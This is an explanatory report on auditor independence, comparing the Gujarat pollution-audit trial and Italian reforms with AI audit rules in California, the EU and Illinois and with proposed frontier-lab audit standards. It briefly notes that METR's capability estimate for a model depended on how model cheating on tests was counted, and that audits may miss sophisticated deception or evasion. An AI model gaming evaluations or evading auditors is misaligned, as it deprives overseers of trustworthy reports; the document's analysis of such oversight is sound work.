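The new system did not eliminate false reporting, as the 39% figure shows, but it did change how the same firms behaved. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms joining the new system.

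The trial is encouraging for AI auditing because it suggests that regulators can get better reports without first finding unusually honest auditors. But much of the cheating in Gujarat was probably deliberate, and an auditor who knows the true reading can start reporting it. The trial is therefore less reassuring about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in accountants, which persisted even when the accountants were paid to be accurate.

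### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the fall was mainly in water pollution, and the researchers found no statistically significant change in air pollution. A few very dirty plants in the old system also increased the estimated effect, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

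The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit.

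The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Four changes in one package

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got the same package. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not have tested each part separately with any precision.

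They also argue that the parts depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone occasionally checks the readings. If nobody checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent readings. An auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees still can't afford to take all the samples.

The trial also provides some separate evidence on pay for accuracy. Pollution readings from auditors in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. The bonuses may well have caused the jump. But the auditors had also just seen how accurate their first-year readings were, and the researchers had reassigned them to different plants, so other explanations are possible.

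Back-checks may have improved accuracy on their own. Under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately soon after a back-check at a plant they audited, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

### What happened after the trial

The state regulator approved the reforms in 2012, but they did not take effect until 2015 because it needed the court's permission. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL presents this as a statewide expansion of the tested reforms, but does not mention that on-site back-checks were missing. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator had still not introduced them by 2019, and its officials were only reviewing the auditors' reports.

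3ie helped fund the trial and has an interest in showing that it was influential, which makes this admission more believable. A former official told 3ie that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. Neither organisation reports a new measurement of auditors' accuracy since 2015, so it is unclear how much of the improvement lasted. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

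In August 2025, India's national government issued rules that match part of the trial's design. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment of auditors, but they also refer twice to audits that the company itself assigns, and do not explain how these fit with random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They create an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include repeat measurements.

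Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest in companies paying their auditors. It also reports that almost half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, which could make it hard for the boards to act on honest reports. The news agency ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that the environment minister was promoting the audits as mandatory for industry in June 2026.

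### Random assignment in Italy

Italy has tried random assignment on a larger scale. Professional auditors must approve the accounts of Italian towns, and mayors used to choose the auditors. A 2011 reform replaced this choice with a random draw. Each town switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later.

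Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term and 31% lived in the town they audited. Afterwards, both shares fell to about 1% or less. Towns spent 9% more on repaying debt and their budget surpluses rose by 8%, mostly because they collected more property tax. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and so was still hoping for reappointment. This supports the worry about repeat business in AI auditing.

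The study provides more evidence than the Gujarat trial about the effect of taking away the choice of auditor, but it doesn't isolate that effect completely, because the reform also brought in thousands of new auditors, who account for much of the improvement in small towns. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. In 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees, so even a successful reform may not last if the audited parties have enough political influence.

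### Disclosure can backfire

Random assignment takes the choice of auditor away from the company. A much easier remedy is to let the company choose its auditor and require the two to disclose their relationship. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is also the main protection in much AI testing, including METR's reports and Epoch AI's list of funders.

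Experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two problems with disclosing conflicts of interest. People did not discount advice from a biased adviser enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt that having given fair warning gave them more moral licence to exaggerate, and they had a reason to exaggerate further to offset any discount.

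Suppose an item is worth $20, but an adviser with a hidden conflict of interest values it at $24 and the client believes the estimate. After disclosing the conflict, the adviser raises the estimate to $28. The client subtracts $2 and settles on $26, which is further from the true value than $24.

Later research is mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that disclosure helped in some experiments, but argue that it works best in those that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain co-wrote the original study, so this is partly a defence of earlier work. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have a reputation to protect, though disclosure may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients.

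None of this justifies secrecy, which kept outsiders from questioning FrontierMath's ties to OpenAI. But a reader who learns that a vendor paid its auditor still can't tell whether to subtract 0.02 or 0.2 from the published impact ratio.

### Credit ratings and reputation

AI auditors might also stay honest to protect their reputations. Credit rating agencies have the same incentive. They tell investors how likely a borrower is to repay, and their ratings are worth little if investors stop believing them. But the issuer, the company or bank selling the debt, usually pays for the rating.

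Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a security from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those securities collapsed with the housing market.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of rating agencies that point to the same incentive. In the first, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The second compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

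Reputation has some value. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's old system. Investors eventually find out which borrowers default, but if an AI auditor wrongly clears a hiring tool, rejected applicants may never find out, so the auditor's reputation may not suffer.

### From chimneys to AI

A back-check works well on a chimney because the pollutant has a fixed legal limit and a second team can measure it with the same equipment a few days later. Hiring audits come closest to this. A second auditor could easily recompute the impact ratios, but would need the full records, because repeating the calculation on the rows the first auditor received would reproduce any cherry-picking. The second auditor would also need to be free to split the data by job, which the pooled audit of pymetrics did not do.

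Frontier models are much harder to check this way. For example, METR's estimate of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two honest testers could reach very different results. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would do best to predict the other's answer. Back-checks could still verify simpler facts, such as whether the tester ran the tests it reported and whether the lab supplied the same model it later released.

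Secrecy is another obstacle. A plant loses little when a second team samples its wastewater, but someone repeating METR's autumn work at Anthropic would need to see the information the company redacted. Under random assignment, the company would also have no say in who saw it. As a compromise, Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting a company object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but not letting it pick the replacement.

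AI may also have too few competent auditors for random assignment to make much difference. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more wanted to join than the trial could use. Its engineering colleges could also do the back-checks without competing for the audits. In AI, a firm might have to check a rival that would later check it, which would give both a reason to be lenient. Frontier labs are also complicated, so changing auditors every year would waste a lot of time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn about a client.

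Kalkar and colleagues propose a version of the pooled fund for AI. Companies would pay compulsory fees to an administrator, which would choose evaluators by expertise and rotate the work where several were qualified. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. It would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Unlike the Gujarat trial, the proposal has no bonus for accuracy, which seems wise while nobody can reliably measure accuracy.

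More honest audits may achieve little if nothing happens to companies with bad results. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's power, whereas New York City's bias audits have no pass mark. The trial also did not solve the problem of missing audits, since about 30% of plants in each group submitted none in the first year.

New York City could run a similar trial by assigning auditors at random to some of the employers that already publish audits and paying a second auditor to recheck a sample of the results. It would first need a way to get vendors' full records.

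## Auditor rules in California and the European Union

The reforms in Gujarat and Italy took the choice of auditor away from the audited party. California and the European Union have both written rules for outsiders who test AI systems, but they leave that choice with the company. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. Neither law requires any company to have an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements".

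### Which audits the register covers

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law.

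No state law yet requires a company to commission an independent audit of its AI systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis of *AB 1405* found no statute requiring such an audit for any AI system, and the Assembly's analysis of the final bill found none 13 months later. One opponent of the bill pointed out that state law requires audits of some high-risk systems in the public sector, but those requirements do not apply to private vendors or labs.

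Earlier drafts covered only audits that a state statute required, so there might have been no audits to regulate when the register opened. Amendments of 25 August 2026 widened the definition. If a hiring vendor pays a firm in 2029 to check whether its bias controls satisfy California's employment regulations, the firm will have to register even though the audit is voluntary.

The new definition still leaves out a lot of testing. A firm that only calculates impact ratios, or only measures whether a model can break into a network, examines what the system does and not the company's controls. Anthropic made the same distinction when it supported SB 813, arguing that audits assess internal controls while IVOs can assess the models themselves. Self-tests probably fall outside the definition too, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".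 But the ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", so the agency may need to clarify in regulations whether self-tests are covered.

### What registered auditors must disclose

An auditor registers by giving its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits against, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure, which the agency will publish. The 2025 drafts required this procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether the audits met industry standards, and to include documents supporting the auditor's claims about its methods. The final law only requires the auditor to list the standards it applies and describe the basis for its claims, and it allows the auditor to redact trade secrets. The register may therefore not show how an auditor conducts its tests.

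The law requires no exam, licence or minimum experience. The people on an audit must collectively have the skills for it, but the agency does not check whether they do before registering the firm. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

The rules on audit reports are better. A report must set out its scope, results and supporting documents, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also list anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and material gaps in the evidence or access. The published New York City audits seldom described what the auditors had been able to see, so this would be an improvement if anyone outside the company could read it. But the auditor gives the report only to the auditee, and the law does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. If AB 1405 had applied to ORCAA's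 2020 audit, HireVue could still have decided who read the report and on what terms.

The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years, which would help a court or regulator that later asked for them.

AB 1405 also gives whistleblowers narrow protection. An auditor may not stop its employees from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that the auditor is breaking the rules, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection does not cover an employee who reports that the audited product is dangerous, unless the auditor has also broken the rules, for instance by leaving the danger out of its report.

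Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, or refer the case to the Attorney General. The law itself sets no fine. It relies on complaints, as New York City does, but outsiders who cannot read an audit will rarely have grounds to complain about it. The agency expects to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the scheme.

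### The lost cooling-off period

AB 1405 once required cooling-off periods before and after an audit. From the start, the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee within 12 months of finishing the audit. A second ban, added in April 2025, barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its *AB 1405* analysis that its amendments would "further restrict the revolving door". The California Senate Judiciary Committee said both bans were meant to prevent "possible collusion".

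The August 2026 amendments removed the 12-month ban on joining the auditee after an audit. The final law instead forbids people working on an audit to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while the audit is under way. It also keeps a narrower version of the other 12-month ban: an auditor may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit. The official summary omits this second rule, which makes it look as though both 12-month bans were removed.

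| Situation | Draft of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor joins the auditee a month after the audit | Banned | Allowed |
| An auditor negotiates for a job with the auditee during the audit | Not mentioned | Banned |
| An auditor worked on the audited product for the auditee six months ago | Banned | Banned |
| An auditor had an unrelated job at the auditee six months ago | Banned | Allowed, unless the tie would reasonably be expected to impair independence |

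The legislature's analyses give no reason for the change and describe the August amendments only in general terms, such as creating standards for auditors and refining definitions. There are two possible reasons, but both are guesses. California law voids most agreements that stop people from taking a new job, and the earlier draft had to override that rule explicitly. Also, few people have the skills to audit advanced AI, and some might refuse the work if it closed off a year of jobs at the leading labs.

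The final law is still stricter than New York City's independence test, which has no look-back period for former employees who did not work on the tool. The law also bars auditors from reviewing systems or controls that they materially helped to design or run. But the ban on negotiating a job during an audit addresses the less important part of the problem. An auditor who hopes to join a lab has a reason to please it from the first day, whether or not they have mentioned a job, and can now apply as soon as the audit ends. A 12-month wait would weaken that incentive.

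The law does not limit how many years in a row a company can use the same auditor. It also states that reasonable pay for an audit is not, by itself, a forbidden interest.

AB 1405 partially exempts accountants. Licensed accountants and accounting firms must still register, but they can meet the bill's rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own standards, provided that the report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board had opposed the bill, warning of inconsistent audits and overlapping regulators, and the exemption addresses the concern about overlap. The profession's standards are much more developed than anything in AI auditing, but in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, the judgement of auditors from a Big Four accounting firm shifted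 with the client.

### How California will designate verification organisations

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an IVO, the application requirements, and procedures for suspending one. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets no deadline for the agency to designate any IVOs.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and reaches its conclusions free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay an IVO at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban such fees, although a bonus for a clean report would presumably breach its general rule on independence.

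SB 813 changed even more than AB 1405 in the legislature. The March 2025 version would have had the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging models, and the Attorney General could not have modified it.

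That would have given developers a strong incentive to shop for a lenient certifier, because its certificate would have protected them as well as one from a strict certifier. Under the final law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm, which removes most of that incentive. The law also states that nobody has to hire an IVO.

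As late as July 2026, the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for advanced safety. The legislature dropped the commission in August. Organizations applying to become IVOs will instead propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency will judge whether they qualify. Two IVOs could therefore examine the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions, and a developer could hire the one it expected to be easier.

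The final law also requires less reporting than the 2025 drafts, which would have made certifiers publish combined results of their assessments and report whether developers had carried out the remedies. An IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature must cover its methods, funding and governance, but need not include its findings. If the IVO redacts anything, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

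### Supporters and opponents in California

Anthropic supported both laws and argued that independent experts should "check the homework" of AI developers. In June 2026 it went much further, proposing that developers of advanced AI be legally required to hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would read the unredacted risk report and could publish their concerns about it, leaving out confidential information. California's laws contain none of this, so Anthropic gave up little by supporting them, but it would be unfair to say that it wants only a voluntary scheme.

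CalMatters does not list OpenAI among the supporters or opponents. OpenAI and Workday are both members of the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that opposed both bills, though its members may not all share that position. Workday is withholding its own bias tests from the applicants suing it.

In its letter on SB 813, the Business Software Alliance called the scheme premature because California has not decided which uses of AI need outside checking. It also worried that companies would feel pressed to buy voluntary audits in case of a lawsuit, since the law makes some audits relevant in court without specifying who identifies the standards they must follow. Its best objection was that customers and courts may treat the state's designation of an IVO as a sign of quality, even though the law does not require an IVO to have any minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised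 body, or independently validated methods.

The association's alternative is less convincing. It would rather have companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own products. These measures can find real problems, but they are self-tests, so the conflict of interest remains. The shortage of good auditors is a better reason to train and check auditors than to go back to relying on the vendor.

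The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups criticized AB 1405 for mandating audits before standards or qualified auditors existed. Their point about standards was fair, but the bill regulated auditors and did not require any company to hire one. Some supporters also had interests at stake, including A-LIGN, a compliance auditing firm that could gain from a larger market.

### Self-assessment of hiring tools in the European Union

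The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than California by regulating the hiring tools themselves. It treats software as high-risk if it is used to recruit people, filter applications or evaluate candidates, with an exception for some minor uses. The vendor must manage the tool's risks, examine its data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it.

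Before selling the tool, the vendor must also establish that it meets these requirements. Article 43 of the Act lets vendors of hiring tools do this through "internal control", which means that they assess themselves, with no outside auditor at any stage. The vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

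The rules are stricter for some biometric systems. If vendors have not fully applied official technical standards, a notified body (an outside assessor approved by a national authority) must examine these systems. The European Commission could later extend outside assessment to hiring tools. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment is limited at first because professional certifiers mostly have experience in product safety and AI poses different kinds of risk. California's business groups made a similar argument about immature auditors.

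The EU relies on the threat of later inspection to keep vendors honest. National authorities can demand a vendor's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Breaching the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. These fines are far larger than New York City's, but they deter little if authorities seldom inspect vendors.

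Applicants will be able to see the tool's database entry, including its instructions for use. The instructions must, where appropriate, describe how well the tool performs for particular groups. The Act does not require the vendor to publish impact ratios or the tests behind its declaration.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring tools. The later date applies only once the amending law is in force.

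### Outside evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice

For the most capable general-purpose models, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It does not require outside testing. The expectation that outsiders will test the models comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

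Developers that follow this chapter have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process.
- The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one.

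The first exception saves effort on minor releases. If a lab has had one model tested thoroughly and then releases a smaller one that is no better at anything dangerous, a second outside test may add little. But the lab makes this comparison itself, so it can decide whether its own judgement gets an outside check.

The second exception is realistic, since METR and similar groups cannot meet the demand for their work. But it gives a lab less reason to offer terms that good evaluators would accept. To guard against this, the Code requires a lab that finds no evaluator to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The lab must also justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

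After release, signatories also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any available chains of thought. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. A lab may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules would protect researchers who study a released model from the kind of editorial control in OpenAI's contracts.

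Only the lab and the AI Office see most of the evidence. The lab sends the office a full report on each model, with any outside evaluations that confidentiality allows it to share. The lab publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. Signing the Code was voluntary, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026, so a lab that signed the Code and ignored it would be taking a legal risk.

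### What American states require of frontier labs

California regulates frontier labs through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. A large lab must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A lab that used none can say so and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes the same approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

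Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first law in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The version passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the audits in 2028 and applies to labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

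The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published, though the lab can require the auditor to read them at the lab and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows. METR had to negotiate comparable terms with each lab.

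The Illinois audit, however, checks only whether a lab has complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. It does not assess whether the lab's models are safe, so a lab with a lax framework could pass. Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds before its August 2026 risk report, and an Illinois auditor would compare the company's conduct with the new wording.

| Rules | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What the tester can see | What becomes public |
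|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | The company | The company | No guaranteed access, but the report must list gaps | Details about the auditor, not the audit |
| California, SB 813 | The company, if it wants an IVO | The company, regardless of the result | No guaranteed access | The criteria for designation, not the findings |
| EU, hiring tools | The vendor tests itself | The vendor | Everything, as it is the vendor's own product | A database entry and declaration |
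| EU, Code of Practice | The lab | No fixed rule, but access after release is free | Adequate access and information | A summary, where necessary |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The lab, if it wants one | No rule | No guaranteed access | A summary of outsiders' involvement |
| Illinois | The lab | The lab, regardless of the result | Everything reasonably necessary | A summary and the redacted report |

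Illinois has the strongest rules on access and publication, and the EU's Code gives evaluators the most freedom to publish their own findings. But no regime in the table assigns testers at random or pays a second tester to repeat part of the work, as the Gujarat trial did.

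## Proposed standards for auditing frontier labs

Illinois will give a lab's auditor a right to the evidence it needs, but much of the research on AI auditing does not involve an outside auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine how a model works with the software and people around it. Nearly 75% took an internal approach. Most of the auditors were neither external nor independent, and over half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role. In 47% of them, the system's own developers took part. Davis and colleagues suggest this may be because insiders already have the data and model parameters that an audit needs.

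The review is weaker evidence about what frontier labs do today, because its literature search dates from November 2024, about two thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying one, and under 30% concern general-purpose or generative AI. But *Audit Cards* (2025) found a related gap in published AI evaluations, most of which omit the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

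Three proposals published between December 2025 and November 2026 would set firmer rules. People who evaluate AI systems helped write all three, so they know the practical problems well but would also gain if more labs had to hire evaluators.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside experts to check labs' safety and security claims using confidential information. The lead author works at AVERI, which OpenAI alumni founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. The other 47 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and not all of them endorse every claim. The title page lists no funder.

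The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how strong a conclusion an audit can support. The costs are very rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, its chain of thought and some internal information | Gaps between written policy and practice |
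| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months, $1 million or more | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing power, and interviews across the company | Long-running concealment, and problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years, several million dollars a year | Every model, and any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

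The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for detecting selective reporting. An AAL-1 auditor largely relies on the lab's account of what it did, while an AAL-2 auditor also repeats a sample of the lab's tests and reads some of the logs, which can reveal that the lab published only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

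Under the proposed standards, auditors would also assess the whole company, as METR did in its pilot with four labs. An audit of only a lab's best-behaved public model can be accurate but miss a riskier internal one. A correct finding can also go out of date within days if the lab gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter, so auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds.

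### Fees and shares

Brundage and colleagues would ban fees that depend on the result. They acknowledge that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect more work, or continued access, after a favourable report. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited lab would have to pay the auditor. For the lower levels, they urge research into other ways of paying auditors, with progress by the end of 2026.

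An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for a material share of its revenue. Other fields often limit that share to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier labs and charged them all the same would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. There may not be enough frontier labs for that, so the paper sets no figure and suggests that AI may need a higher limit. A firm could also take on other kinds of clients, which would be easier for a large accounting firm than for a small group of AI specialists.

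Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the lab they audit and disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the audit could hold shares in the lab but would have to disclose them. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs, they explain, so excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. They also suggest that if a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people who have recently left a lab, those people could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question.

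This allowance could reintroduce a conflict of interest. Suppose a subcontractor with $500,000 of shares in a lab runs the tests for dangerous abilities, and a lead auditor with no shares writes up the results. The lead auditor depends on the subcontractor's judgement, and the experiments by Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosing the shares would not reliably correct for any bias. The paper considers a worse case, in which the lead auditor is only a front. It says this could happen under any conflict rules, and suggests making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

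### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is stricter about shares. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. This rule would bar the subcontractor in the example from the evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version of AEF-1 in December 2025 as a set of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. At least four of AEF-1's authors also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for either. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone create a biological threat, helped develop the standard and has adopted it. METR staff also contributed, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Neither organisation states in its account who funded the work.

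SecureBio explains how it meets the standard, and adds some stricter practices of its own:

- **Access:** It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to assess something relevant, it says so in its public report.
- **Independence:** It accepts money from some for-profit companies to cover the cost of testing, but never on condition of a particular result. It discloses whether it received funding, along with other relevant conflicts.
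- **Transparency:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. A developer can ask it to redact confidential business information, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It also states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

These terms leave the lab much less room to suppress a bad result than OpenAI's published contract excerpts, which require testers to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. But labs don't have to accept a standard that evaluators adopt, and a lab that dislikes the terms can hire someone else. SecureBio's account includes no rule on who chooses the evaluator.

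### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require companies to share what evaluators need, which California's SB 813 does not do. The four authors work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, Humane Intelligence, Civitaas Insights and Virginia State University, and their paper names no funder. They want independent verification organisations (IVOs) to evaluate both the labs and the businesses that use AI. That would cover more everyday harms and create more work for evaluators.

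Before testing begins, the IVO would record a plan that lists its questions, its methods and the evidence it needs. Recording the plan first would make it harder to run several analyses and report only the best one. A separate oversight body would check that the IVO's requests for evidence were proportionate. A company that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides could not agree, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision.

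If evidence is still missing, the IVO must report what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. Under the paper's proposal, "insufficient evidence" is a valid conclusion, so that a company cannot earn a pass by withholding information.

This would make a lab's silence more informative. In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers assume the worst about silence because they know that the seller has something to reveal, and the public could learn the same about a lab from a record of its refusal. The report would need to give the reason for the gap, though. The paper requires a public statement of the evaluation's limits, but does not explicitly require that statement to distinguish a lab that refused to share its logs from one that never kept any. Without that distinction, readers could mistake a lab that refused for one that had no logs.

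### A lab that refuses to share its test logs

Suppose an invented lab, Alder, announces that its new model could not complete any of the lab's 200 internal hacking tests. Its auditor spends three weeks testing the model and finds nothing alarming. The auditor then asks for the logs of the 200 tests, to see whether Alder ran others that it left out and whether it gave the model a fair chance to succeed. Alder refuses, citing trade secrets.

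Under *Frontier AI Auditing*, the result depends on the level of the audit. AAL-1 does not require test logs, so the auditor could publish a favourable but limited conclusion that three weeks of testing found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability, but it could not say that it had verified Alder's 200 results. AAL-2 includes samples of the logs, so without them the auditor could not give that level of assurance for the claim. Under the paper's standards, auditors also make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. If Alder had also turned down an offer to have the auditor read the logs at its offices, trade secrets would be a weak justification for refusing. The auditor could then report that Alder had refused without good reason and that the logs may not support its claim.

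An evaluator that applied AEF-1 as SecureBio does would publish its own test results, the model versions it tested, how long it had access and who paid. It would also say that it could not assess Alder's claim without the logs and explain how this affected its judgement of the risk, but it would not have to assume that the logs were unfavourable to Alder.

Under the IVO proposal, the dispute would go to arbitration before the IVO published anything. If Alder still refused to comply, the IVO's public statement would give the result of its own tests and report "insufficient evidence" on the 200 internal ones. The oversight body would receive the full report. This conclusion would not reduce the IVO's pay, which would depend on completing the agreed work.

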